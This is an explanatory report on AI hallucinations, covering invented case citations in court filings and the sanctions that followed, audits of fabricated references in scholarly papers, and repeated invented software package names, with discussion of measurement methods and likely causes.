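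The *Tinch* citation shows how plausible the details can be. A lawyer's brief attributed the case to a Pennsylvania state court, with a docket number and the date 27 March 2019. The Westlaw number in the citation belongs to *Dolberry*, a real decision that a federal court in New York issued one day later. Westlaw assigns these numbers roughly in order through the year, so the number was about right for the date. A reader could discover the mistake only by looking up the citation.

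The false quotation is also plausible because it resembles what the Supreme Court decided in *Chambers*, a leading case on exactly that power. A judge who knew *Chambers* well might have missed the fabrication.

An invented case stands out because its holding suits the argument so well. Lawyers who research real cases often have to settle for one that nearly fits and then explain the difference. A model asked for a case that supports a point can invent one with that point as its holding. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, the fake cases were removed from the brief, but the statements of law they had supported stayed in. The judge ruled that this was not a correction and called it a cover-up. The resulting fines and fees totaled $110,204, the largest sum in the database for a case involving an American lawyer.

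In 2025, a judge in Laredo, Texas, sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited only one real case, which the lawyer had taken from the other side. In a High Court dispute over $21 million between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a real senior judge.

Courts can find it hard to get a straight answer about invented cases. *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (Court News Ohio, 2026) describes the conduct of Arleesha Wilson, whom the Ohio Supreme Court suspended in November 2026. Wilson had sued the city of Cleveland on behalf of a security company, and the city told the federal court that four cases in her brief did not exist. The judge ordered her to produce them or explain why she couldn't, and she filed 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a hearing she offered three other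 cases instead, some with slightly different names and others from different years or courts. She admitted using AI only when the judge asked her directly.

Somebody determined to find a match for an invented name can usually find something similar. The federal judge also found that Wilson had misrepresented seven other cases in the same brief. The misrepresentations therefore outnumbered the inventions, although the inventions were what gave her away. (The suspension also covered neglected clients and more than $647,000 in unpaid judgments, so it is not a measure of what four fake cases cost a lawyer.)

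Some judges now worry that their own decisions could lead to more fake citations. One British tribunal judge refused to name cases that were probably fake in a published decision, because a language model might learn the names from it and cite them again.

### Which courts and questions drew the most errors

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), the first large study of legal hallucinations, tested four models of the time with questions about a random sample of federal cases. Some questions were simple, such as which court decided a case, and others required legal understanding, such as what its central holding was or whether two decisions agreed. GPT-4 gave false answers to 58 percent of the questions and Llama 2 to 88 percent.

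The models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on cases from the district courts, the lowest level of the federal system. They also did better on prominent cases than on obscure ones. This matches the pattern in scholarly references, where models do best on famous papers. It is a problem for most people in litigation, who are in a trial court with an ordinary dispute and need a decision about similar facts, which a landmark Supreme Court case seldom provides.

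Errors were most common on the harder questions. The models did about as well as random guessing when asked whether two cases agreed. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of the study's answers on central holdings by hand against Westlaw and found that only 42 were right. That sample may not be typical, and all these models are several generations old. But people writing briefs ask for holdings, and that was among the requests the models handled worst.

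### Have the models become worse?

Liu and colleagues tested eight generations of ChatGPT, each once the default for free users. They gave every model the same 92 requests for legal documents, modelled on filings that had got people into trouble, and checked the resulting citations, more than 8,000 in all, in Westlaw and a free database. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match its number.

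The early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25 percent of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for the best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. That increase is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones. The typical case that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times, compared with 105 for one GPT-4o model. This is a harder task, so the raw rates probably understate how much the newer models improved.

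Worse models can't explain most of the rise in 2025. Models invented a far larger share of their citations in 2023, when courts around the world dealt with a handful of incidents, than in 2025, when they dealt with hundreds. The jump to GPT-5.1 came too late to explain the rise, because Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025) had already found a sevenfold increase by October 2025. Models in between may have been worse than the best GPT-4o, but they would have had to be implausibly worse to account for an increase that large.

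The models are still partly to blame. GPT-5.1 could have left out cases it was unsure of, but about one in fifteen of its citations was bad. At that rate, if errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 74 percent chance of containing at least one bad one. This fits the view that models are trained to guess. That view explains why models invent cases, but not why courts found so many more invented cases in 2025.

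### Are more people using them?

More people are certainly using AI in court. Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden ‘AI Tax’ May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) reports that nearly 70 percent of surveyed lawyers used AI in legal research. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates, law students who work at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier.

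*The New Pro Se* (2026) looked at people without lawyers, using about 2.8 million federal civil filings from 2008 to 2025. The share of plaintiffs representing themselves rose from 11.33 percent before generative AI became widespread to 16.94 percent afterwards. In two types of case where the rise was especially large, the study searched complaints for signs of AI drafting and subtracted the rate at which the same signs appeared in older complaints. That left 13.9 percent of recent complaints, excluding those on standard forms. The flagged complaints contained more citations than the others and came disproportionately from people filing for the first time. More filings by newcomers, each with more citations, would produce more invented cases even if models stayed the same.

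State courts hear nearly all American cases, and the numbers are higher there. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* found signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* adds that the figure, which excludes debt collection cases, was similar in San Francisco.

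Such estimates depend heavily on the method. One detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers calibrated their detectors on filings from Charlotin's database, where they could be confident that somebody had used AI. Their estimate is the share of complaints that look more like those filings than like ones written before ChatGPT. This estimate may miss people who use AI carefully and rewrite its output.

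Wider use is probably the largest cause of the rise in 2025, but it is unlikely to be the only one. Entries involving American lawyers rose about fifteenfold in one year, from 14 to 207. If twice as many lawyers used AI in 2025 as in 2024, and each used it twice as much, that would explain a fourfold rise and leave a further increase of nearly fourfold unexplained. The unexplained part would be even larger if models were also inventing cases less often.

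### Are courts catching more of them?

Better detection could explain much of that gap. By 2025 most judges had heard of *Mata*, and opposing lawyers had learned that finding a fake could earn them money. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered fake citations in their filing. Courts have also admonished lawyers for failing to notice fakes in an opponent's filings, according to an ABA Journal report reposted by Currier (2026).

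Opposing lawyers can't always be relied on to catch invented cases. A lawyer who hasn't looked up the cases in their own brief is unlikely to look up the other side's. In June 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reported that a judge had removed lawyers after finding that both sides had used AI to argue.

Software is starting to help. Liu and colleagues built a system in which GPT-5 searches legal databases before it decides whether a citation is sound, and tested it on 1,300 excerpts, most of them from old briefs into which they had inserted errors. It caught 84.4 percent of the errors and was very reliable on cases that did not exist. But its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 55.0 percent. Together the two figures imply that about three in five alarms were false, so a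 court using it would still need people to check the results. (Some alarms were useful surprises, because the system also found genuine typos that the original lawyers had missed.)

Nobody has measured how the chance of detection changed between 2024 and 2025, so we can only guess how much it contributed to the rise. Charlotin began collecting decisions in April 2025 and may well have missed more from before then than since, which would also make the rise look steeper than it was.

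### What the apparent decline in 2026 suggests

Charlotin largely credits the decline to better models and tools, and he may be right. Use of AI still seems to be growing, and judges and opponents have more reason to look for fakes than they had in 2025. If AI use and scrutiny are both rising while the number of decisions falls, then either models are inventing fewer cases or people are checking more before they file. That would be the first sign in court data that the problem is easing, and it favours the view that newer models and search tools are ending it.

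Besides delay, another possibility is that judges stopped writing about fakes as they became routine, which would reduce the number of decisions without any change in the filings. The errors may also have shifted from invented cases to false quotations and misread holdings, which fewer people notice. If search tools lead models to cite real cases for points those cases don't support, new entries in the database will fall faster than the number of errors in filings.

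It is difficult to test with these data whether unchecked use is to blame, since every invented case in a filing got past somebody's check. But some decisions show that ignorance is not always the reason. In August 2026 a British disciplinary tribunal struck Kumar, a foreign lawyer, off its register. He had used AI again after learning that his earlier submissions contained errors. The tribunal did not accuse him of dishonesty. It also considered a criminal conviction, but said it would have imposed the same penalty for the AI use alone.

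### The missing rate

A rate, such as the number of invented cases per thousand AI-assisted filings, would make this easier to settle, but nobody counts AI-assisted filings. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, divided the roughly 40 million American cases filed since the start of 2023 by the 955 or so American incidents known at the time, and got one documented incident per 41,000 cases. That figure is too low to be a useful estimate of the risk, because the 40 million cases include those in which nobody used AI, and the incidents include only the fakes that a court wrote about.

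In *A Typology of Typos*, Sobel, Liu and Park searched millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 for invalid case citations and found no spike after language models arrived (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations*, 2026). About 6 percent of citations were defective in every year, including the years when people wrote them all. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point to a lawyer who, before chatbots, cited *Vela v. City of Houston* with volume number 216 instead of 276. Software can mistake such a typo for an invented case.

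The absence of a spike is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose AI wrote a tenth of all citations and got 6.57 percent of them wrong, as GPT-5.1 did, while people got 6 percent of the rest wrong. The overall error rate would be 6.06 percent, too small a change for anyone to notice. This comparison is rough because the two studies define an error differently. The harm would still have changed, because the *Vela* citation has a typo but refers to a real decision, while *Varghese* is an invented case. Sobel and colleagues say that telling hallucinations from human error at scale is remarkably hard.

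A smaller study with more checking by hand would do better. Researchers could draw a random sample of briefs from each year since 2019, look up every citation with software, and check by hand each one the software can't find. They would count only cases that can't be found under any name or number, and subtract the rate from before ChatGPT. If one brief in 200 contained an invented case, a sample of 10,000 would turn up about 50 such briefs, with a margin of error of about 14, which would be enough to tell whether the rate had halved from one year to the next.

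Researchers could also find the detection rate from the same sample by reading the rest of each docket to see whether the judge or the opponent had noticed the fake. To learn how many of the briefs involved AI, they could ask in confidence the people who filed them. AI companies could supply the remaining figure by sampling real requests for case law, with users' details removed, and checking how many of the cases in the replies exist.

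## Invented references in scholarly papers and how far models are the cause

Researchers can calculate the rate of invented references in scholarly papers, a figure that is missing for court filings, because journals and preprint servers publish whole reference lists, including those nobody has complained about. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (May 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and estimated that four archives took in about 147,000 invented references during 2025. An audit published in *The Lancet* the same month, by a group led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, found 4,046 invented references in about three years of biomedical papers. Both teams drew on the same biomedical archive, but their rates for the second half of 2025 differ by a factor of about 27.

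### How the larger count works

Zhao and colleagues took references from arXiv, from bioRxiv and SSRN (similar servers for the life sciences and the social sciences), and from a tenth of the recent papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles. They asked only whether a work with the cited title exists. That meant leaving out the 18.2 percent of references that gave no title. The rest went through four stages:

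1. Software searched for each title in a merged copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large open catalogues of research. It accepted small differences, such as three changed characters or a missing subtitle, and matched 95.1 percent of the references.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked out news articles, government reports and other non-academic sources among the leftovers. Removing these cut the unmatched share to 2.33 percent.
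3. The same model re-read the remaining references in case the software had extracted the wrong title. A second search then cut the unmatched share to 1.54 percent.
4. The researchers looked up the rest in Google Scholar. A reference passed if Google Scholar listed the work itself or showed at least three mentions of it elsewhere.

Many references that fail all four stages are real, for instance because the journal is obscure or the software garbled the title. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share of such failures was fairly steady in all four archives. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat that earlier level as ordinary error and count only the excess over baseline:

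excess = share unmatched this month − share unmatched in November 2022

They made this comparison within each venue, so that a shift towards poorly indexed journals would not look like a rise in invented references. The method gives a total without labelling individual references, but it also gives the probability that an unmatched reference is invented. If the baseline is 0.3 percent and the excess is also 0.3 percent, that probability is one half.

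| Archive | References collected | Excess in August 2025 | Estimated inventions that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The last count is large because it appears to cover all of PubMed Central, scaled up from the 10 percent sample. The 2025 total also relies on a fitted growth curve for the last four months of the year.

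SSRN's high rate calls for caution because that month's papers may be an unusual selection. Dividing 767 by 1.91 percent gives about 40,000 references for the month, roughly a tenth of the number expected from the archive's total.

Unmatched references could be rising because catalogues are likely to be less complete for the newest works. To test this, Zhao and colleagues had eight students search the internet, without AI tools, for 100 unmatched references from each archive (*Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*). In all four samples, the share that turned out not to exist agreed with the share the method predicted. This rules out gaps in the catalogues as the cause of most of the excess, but with 100 references per archive, the margin of error is around ten percentage points, too wide to confirm the exact rates.

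Several of the researchers' choices lower the estimate. An invented reference is not counted if it uses a real title with changed authors, or if at least three other papers have cited it. For PubMed Central, the researchers dropped references to any venue that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023, because many of these were real journals in other languages. That rule also removes every reference to an invented journal.

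An excess of 0.39 percent implies a good deal of unchecked use. If a model invents 10 percent of the references it writes and authors remove none of them, then about 4 percent of all references on arXiv came straight from a model. If authors catch half of the invented references, the figure is about 8 percent.

### Which papers contain invented references

Zhao and colleagues argue that the rise is spread across many papers rather than caused by a few bad ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by only 0.1 points. In PubMed Central, the figures were 1.4 and 0.02 points.

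For PubMed Central, however, these numbers are hard to reconcile. An average paper there has 51 references, so an excess of 0.27 percent means about 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. A rise of 1.4 percentage points means 140 more lightly affected papers per 10,000. An average paper in that group has at most five unmatched references, so the 140 papers together would contain at most about 700 invented ones. Fabrication may be widespread, but unless the two figures cover different periods, perhaps half of the invented references must be in papers where more than a tenth of the reference list is fake.

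To test whether invented references accompany AI-assisted writing, the researchers ran Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, on a tenth of arXiv's abstracts. Subfields with more AI-style writing had more invented references, with a correlation of 0.441, or 0.363 using a second detector. The first figure means that AI-style writing accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields, which leaves room for other causes. Individual papers showed the same link. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers tested abstracts rather than reference lists, and someone may polish an abstract with a model after collecting every reference by hand.

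Papers with invented references come disproportionately from inexperienced authors and small teams. On arXiv, the last author of such a paper had 62 percent fewer pre-2023 publications than the last author of a comparable paper. The gap was 73 percent on SSRN and 27 percent in PubMed Central. By 2025 these authors were publishing about as much as their peers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that newcomers use models more readily and are less likely to notice when a cited paper doesn't exist. Both explanations are consistent with unchecked use being the cause, and the second would apply even if everyone used the same tools. In larger teams, a co-author may notice an invented reference that the first author missed.

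The author names in invented references also suggest that models produced them. Compared with authors in real references, those named in invented ones were 22 percent less likely to match any existing researcher in the area. Those who did match had 69 percent more publications and 58 percent more citations than authors in comparable real references, and they more often had male names. A model that writes likely text would tend to produce famous names because they appear more often in its training data, whereas a tired author copying out a reference would have no reason to substitute them. The real references in the same papers also lean towards prominent authors. Perhaps a model suggested many of those too, in which case the invented references are only the visible part of a larger shift in who gets cited.

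### What moderators and reviewers let through

arXiv gave the researchers a rare look at what it turns away. Among 30,981 rejected submissions, the excess reached 2.2 percent by August 2025, several times the rate on the site itself. But because arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of the invented references submitted to it still got through.

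arXiv's moderators don't audit reference lists. They may look only at a title and abstract, or at papers that software has flagged for odd features, which can include a strange bibliography. The 21 percent they stop is therefore mostly a by-product of rejecting papers that are poor in other ways.

Journals have reviewers who read the whole paper, but they seem to catch even fewer invented references. The researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and estimated that 85.3 percent of the invented references survived. Multiplying the two percentages would not give a rate for the whole system, because they come from different servers. The sample includes only preprints that journals accepted, so it misses any that a reviewer rejected over a fake reference. It does show that revision, copy-editing and typesetting seldom remove one.

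Invented references were clearly more common in the least influential tenth of biomedical journals and clearly less common in the most influential tenth. Among the journals in between, the rate ranged from 0.11 to 0.24 percent, with no consistent trend by influence.

### The Lancet audit

Topaz began his audit after finding a fabricated reference, according to ThePrint. His group, which also ran the biomedical test of 26 models, examined 2.47 million papers added to PubMed Central's open-access collection between January 2023 and mid-February 2026.

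CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how the review checked references. Many references in the archive carry a PubMed identifier, a number assigned to one real article. Software fetched the record for each identifier and compared it with the reference in the citing paper. If the two didn't match, the reference went through several filters and then a search of PubMed, Crossref (the main registry of DOIs), OpenAlex and Google Scholar. References found in none of these counted as fabricated, while those found under a different identifier counted as ordinary errors.

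| Period | Papers with at least one invention | Inventions per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 in the last quarter |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The right-hand column counts fake citations, not affected papers, as Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) makes clear. One paper in 277 is about 36 affected papers per 10,000, so 56.9 fake citations per 10,000 papers is about 1.6 for each affected paper.

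Most affected papers had one or two invented references, but in a 2025 article on a form of urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references the group checked did not exist. Each of the 18 fitted the article's narrow topic and named real urologists. Review articles had 57 percent more invented references per paper than other types. This is worrying because doctors often read a review instead of the original studies.

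A check of 500 records put the audit's precision at 91 percent, so about one in eleven flagged references was not fabricated. If false alarms occurred at a steady rate throughout, they would make up over a third of the low figure for 2023, and the real increase would be steeper than the twelvefold rise the group reported. The researchers did not measure how many fabricated references their software missed.

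At the time of the audit, publishers had not corrected, retracted or taken any other action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers, partly because many had only just come out and journals correct papers slowly. Publishers also disagree about how to respond to an invented reference. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that two former editors of medical journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, want every such paper retracted. Topaz would retract a paper only when the invented references are central to its conclusions, and thinks many of the rest are honest mistakes by people who didn't verify what an AI tool gave them.

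### Why the two audits disagree

Zhao and colleagues reported the share of PubMed Central references that were invented, while Topaz's group reported invented references per 10,000 papers. The two rates still disagree after conversion to the same unit. At 51 references a paper, Zhao and colleagues' 0.27 percent is about 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, compared with 51.3 in the *Lancet* audit for the last quarter of 2025. Zhao and colleagues' monthly count of 8,140 invented references gives a similar rate, about 1,200 per 10,000 papers, because the archive was adding about 66,000 papers a month over the audit's period.

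The most likely reason is that the audit required a PubMed identifier. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), the group kept only references that had one and excluded the other 23 percent. An article that doesn't exist has no identifier, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if it had been given a real article's number. The model might have supplied the number, or software at the publisher or the archive might have matched the reference to the wrong article. A reader who commented on the Retraction Watch story thought software mismatches were more common, and argued that the most blatant fakes are probably among the excluded references.

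The numbers make this plausible. The excluded references average about 11.5 per paper. For both audits to be right, nearly all of the invented references would have to be in this group, and about 1.2 percent of the group would have to be fake. That rate is high but not absurd for a group that includes every reference the archive could not link to a real article.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz's group |
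|---|---|---|
| References checked per paper | up to 51 | 39 |
| Share invented, second half of 2025 | 0.27% | 0.013% |
| Inventions per 10,000 papers | about 1,400 | 51 |
| What counts as an invention | the excess of unmatched titles | a reference with a PubMed identifier that four databases lack |

Topaz's group also set out to avoid false accusations, but each filter that removes false alarms can remove fabricated references too, so the *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) lists the exclusion of references without identifiers among the audit's acknowledged limits.

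The larger estimate may also be too high, because automated searches can make large errors. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) describes one in its author's own work. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17.0 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models matched nothing. When a reader questioned the figures, he checked the papers' source files and found that his software had misread the PDFs. It had joined identifiers to the text after them and had recovered no citations from 16 of the papers. None of the 939 unmatched citations was fabricated. The corrected rate was 13 fabricated references in 9,012, or 0.14 percent.

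Zhao and colleagues' results are much less vulnerable to this kind of error. A constant fault in the software would raise the baseline too, and so cancel out, and people checked samples by hand. Even if the true rate for PubMed Central were half their estimate, it would still be more than ten times Topaz's.

Researchers could settle this by drawing 5,000 of the excluded references from papers published in late 2025 and looking up each one by hand. If the missing identifiers explain the gap, the researchers should find about 58 invented references. If the excluded references are invented no more often than the ones Topaz's group checked, they should find one at most.

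### What scans of conference papers add

Conference proceedings are small enough for people to check every reference suspected of being invented. GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells AI-detection software, ran its citation checker on 4,841 papers accepted for NeurIPS in 2025, and its staff confirmed 100 invented references in 53 of them. The company had earlier scanned 300 submissions to ICLR's 2026 meeting and found more than 50 invented references, some in papers that reviewers had given an average of 8 out of 10. GPTZero profits from publicity about fake references, but anyone can look up the examples it published.

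*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found at least two likely hallucinated references in about one in twenty papers from the same NeurIPS proceedings, whereas GPTZero had found at least one in about one in ninety. The gap is partly a matter of definition, because Russinovich and colleagues also counted real works with a substantially wrong author list. Their scan cost about four cents a paper, so expense is not a good reason for a conference to skip checking.

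Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, report hallucinated references in about 300 papers from six recent conferences on language processing, with a surge in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined research on computing education and found that most suspicious references were ordinary mistakes. Thirty were fabricated, all in papers from 2025 and 2026. At one 2026 conference, 2.3 percent of papers contained fabricated references.

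Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) make the clearest comparison over time in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*. They checked the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences with software that used no AI, then searched by hand for the references it flagged. They found no invented references in 2021 and 38 in 2025, though the 38 include some real papers cited under a reworded title. The 38 were in 13 papers, with some at every conference. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, but no paper acknowledged using it for citations. In one paper whose authors had disclosed using AI only for grammar, a real reference had a web address with a tag that ChatGPT adds to its links.

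| Scan | Papers | Share affected | What makes a paper count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, NeurIPS 2025 | 4,841 | 1.1% | at least one confirmed invention |
| Russinovich and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025 | accepted papers | about 5% | at least two, including wrong author lists |
| Bienz and colleagues, four conferences | 353 | 3.7% | at least one, including reworded titles |
| İlter, surveys of language models | 50 | 8% | at least one confirmed invention |

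These shares are much higher than 1 in 277, partly because computer scientists took up language models early and partly because none of these scans required a PubMed identifier.

### What the inventions look like

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted GPTZero's 100 NeurIPS cases by their most obvious fault:

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Everything invented | 66 | John Smith and Jane Doe on "avatar-based interaction" |
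| Real and invented details mixed | 27 | The authors of a real 2020 paper, with another title and other page numbers |
| A working identifier for a different paper | 4 | An arXiv number that leads to an unrelated article |
| Unfilled template | 2 | An author called "Firstname Lastname" |
| A plausible title that doesn't exist | 1 | A supposed 2023 article on the inner workings of GPT-2 |

Several reviewers had looked at each of these papers, and none seems to have noticed "Firstname Lastname". Reviewers evidently don't check references, even in the field that builds the models.

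Ansari stresses that every case combined two types of fault, and reads this as layered deception that gets past several of a reviewer's checks at once. But he coded all the cases alone and gave each one a primary and a secondary type, so his method guaranteed this result. Some types also naturally occur together, since a fully invented reference will usually have a plausible title.

He also concludes that models usually invent references from scratch and seldom distort real ones. But in İlter's corrected audit, nine of the 13 invented references attached a real work's subject to false authors and an altered title or venue. Two of the nine also gave the real work's correct arXiv number, and one of those credited Self-Refine, a well-known method for having a model revise its own answers, to authors who had nothing to do with it. GPTZero's software flags references it can't find, so it may well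 miss these mixtures of real and false details, and their true proportion is probably higher than 27 percent. Checkers that compare only titles, or only test whether a link works, will also miss many of them.

### Invented authors who keep coming back

Models also tend to repeat certain names when they invent people. For *The Ghost Couple*, a preprint from Samsung's AI centre in Warsaw and the University of Warsaw, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked 20 versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini to make up experts. Claude Sonnet 4 named its expert Elena Vasquez in about two thirds of its replies. When asked for a pair, it paired her with Marcus Chen in 23 percent of replies. One Gemini model chose Aris Thorne 93 percent of the time. The repeated names differ between companies and appear less often in later versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used Vasquez in only 6 percent of replies.

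The researchers then looked for these names in scholarly databases. On Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, they found 1,655 records attributed to one of two journals that don't exist. The records are dated between 2020 and 2023, but the registry's timestamps show that nearly all were added in March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez is the most frequent author, with 77 papers. The other records are suspect because of their journals and dates.

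These records are uploads, not references in papers, so they don't add to the counts above. But each has a genuine DOI, so a catalogue that collects DOIs will list it, and a reference to it would then pass a search by title. Zhao and colleagues already see a growing number of works that exist in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them. As such entries accumulate, an audit that relies on catalogues will undercount invented references.

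### How much of the rise comes from models

Nobody watched a model write any of these references, so the case for models has to compete with other explanations.

The rise in unmatched references is hard to explain by a change in indexing that made more real works unfindable, because it occurred in four archives whose reference lists came from different sources. Hand searches also confirmed that many of the references were invented. The count for the computing conferences rose from zero to 38 under the same procedure. Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026) reports a similar rise in Dutch research, where the share of articles citing nonexistent publications has increased sevenfold since ChatGPT's arrival.

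Paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers who need publications, are a more serious candidate. Topaz's group found 11 papers in one surgical journal with the same two core authors and 15 invented references between them. That is a small part of the 4,046, however, and the group did not determine how many of the others came from mills. Mills also existed well before 2023, while the rate of unmatched references was still flat. If mills caused the rise, they must have changed how they produce papers, most obviously by using language models. In that case the invented references still came from the models, and the mills are an extreme case of using models without checking their output.

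Authors also copy references from one another without looking them up. Ansari traced one invented reference in a NeurIPS paper to the first version of an earlier arXiv paper, which had since corrected it. He suspects that a model learned the fake from that paper, though a person could equally have copied it. Bienz and colleagues note that authors may pick up fakes from Google Scholar in good faith. But copying can't explain much of the excess that Zhao and colleagues measured, because their fourth stage accepts as real any title with at least three mentions elsewhere. This removes popular fakes from their count and leaves mostly inventions that hardly anyone has repeated.

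Models are therefore the most likely source of most of the excess. The timing is harder to explain. Invented references rose fastest from mid-2024, some 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz's group attributes the delay to journals taking 100 to 200 days to publish a paper. Publication time can't fully explain it, because arXiv posts papers within days and its rate rose sharply at about the same time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants made it normal to ask a model for references as well as for help with wording. If so, tools meant to reduce invention may have increased the total by encouraging more people to ask for references. Zhao's group didn't test this directly, and a gradual spread of ordinary chatbots would produce much the same pattern.

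Wider use of models could explain the continuing rise even if the models weren't getting worse. Papers published in early 2026 also contain references that authors collected months earlier, often with older models. The *Lancet* series ends in February 2026, too early to show whether invented references in papers have followed the apparent decline in court cases.

An experiment could test whether models are the source. Researchers would take sentences in which published papers cite nonexistent works, remove the citations, and ask models that were available when the authors were writing to supply a reference from memory. The models must have finished training before the papers appeared, or they could repeat references from their training data. The researchers would then do the same with pre-2022 papers whose references people had garbled without a model's help. If the models often produced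 the same false title or the same wrong authors for the recent papers, but hardly ever for the older ones, the inventions would be hard to explain any other way. A low match rate would be less conclusive, because a model can invent a different reference each time.

Asking authors would be simpler. Journals already write to them when a reference can't be found, and could ask in confidence where it came from, then check the answer against the draft's editing history. A few hundred honest answers would show how many invented references came from each source, such as a chatbot, a search tool or another paper's bibliography.

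## Invented package names and whether they repeat

A model asked twice for a paper on the same topic may invent two different papers. If its inventions vary at random like this, asking again will expose many of them, but if it tends to repeat the same false name, agreement between two answers is weak evidence that the name is real. Code is well suited to testing which happens, because researchers can ask a model thousands of programming questions and use software to check every package name in the replies.

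Most programs depend on packages of code written by other people. A developer downloads a package by typing an install command followed by the package's name. The registry returns whatever it stores under that exact name, or an error if there is no such package.

### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code for *We Have a Package for You!* (2024). About half the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a site for programmers. A Llama 2 model wrote the rest from descriptions of widely used packages.

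The researchers took package names from any install commands in the replies. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and which would help with the original question. This produced 2.23 million names, which they compared with lists of all packages in PyPI and npm in January 2024. The lists did not contain 440,445 of the names (19.7 percent), of which 205,474 were distinct. The commercial models, all from OpenAI, invented 5.2 percent of their package names, and the open models invented 21.7 percent.

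The instructions for listing packages required a reply that began with a package name, which made it hard to answer "none" and could have encouraged invention. But the models invented names at a similar rate in install commands, which they added without being asked. Across the 16 Python tests, 13.8 percent of the names in those commands did not exist, compared with about 16 percent of all the Python package names the models produced.

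Few of the invented names look like typing errors. Only 13.4 percent of the distinct Python names were within two characters of a real one, and nearly half differed by six or more. Packages that had once existed and then disappeared accounted for 0.17 percent, and 8.7 percent were real JavaScript packages that a model had offered for Python.

### Whether the same name comes back

Spracklen and colleagues then chose 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back more than once in 58 percent of cases, including 43 percent where it came back in all ten runs. In 39 percent it never came back.

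Later accounts word these results differently. The researchers' summary, *Package Hallucinations* (2025), gives about 45 percent for names that always returned and about 60 percent for names that returned at least once. The 60 percent figure is consistent with the paper's 39 percent for names that never returned, which leaves 61 percent that returned at least once. The 58 percent figure uses a slightly stricter measure.

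Random slips at a constant rate can't produce this pattern. If every invented name had the same probability p of returning in each run, the expected shares would be:

share returning in all ten runs = p¹⁰

share never returning = (1 − p)¹⁰

The first formula gives 43 percent when p is about 0.92, and the second gives 39 percent when p is about 0.09. So some false names must come up almost every time a prompt is repeated, while others hardly ever recur.

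The 43 percent applies to the invented names that users encounter, not to all the names a model might invent. The initial test was certain to include a name that a model writes every time, but would usually have missed one that it writes once in a hundred runs.

The test settings may also have increased the repetition. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. In the main experiment, the open models wrote code at a temperature of 0.7 but listed packages at 0.01. At 0.01, a model answers the same question almost identically each time. If the repeat test used the same settings, they would explain some of the perfect repetition.

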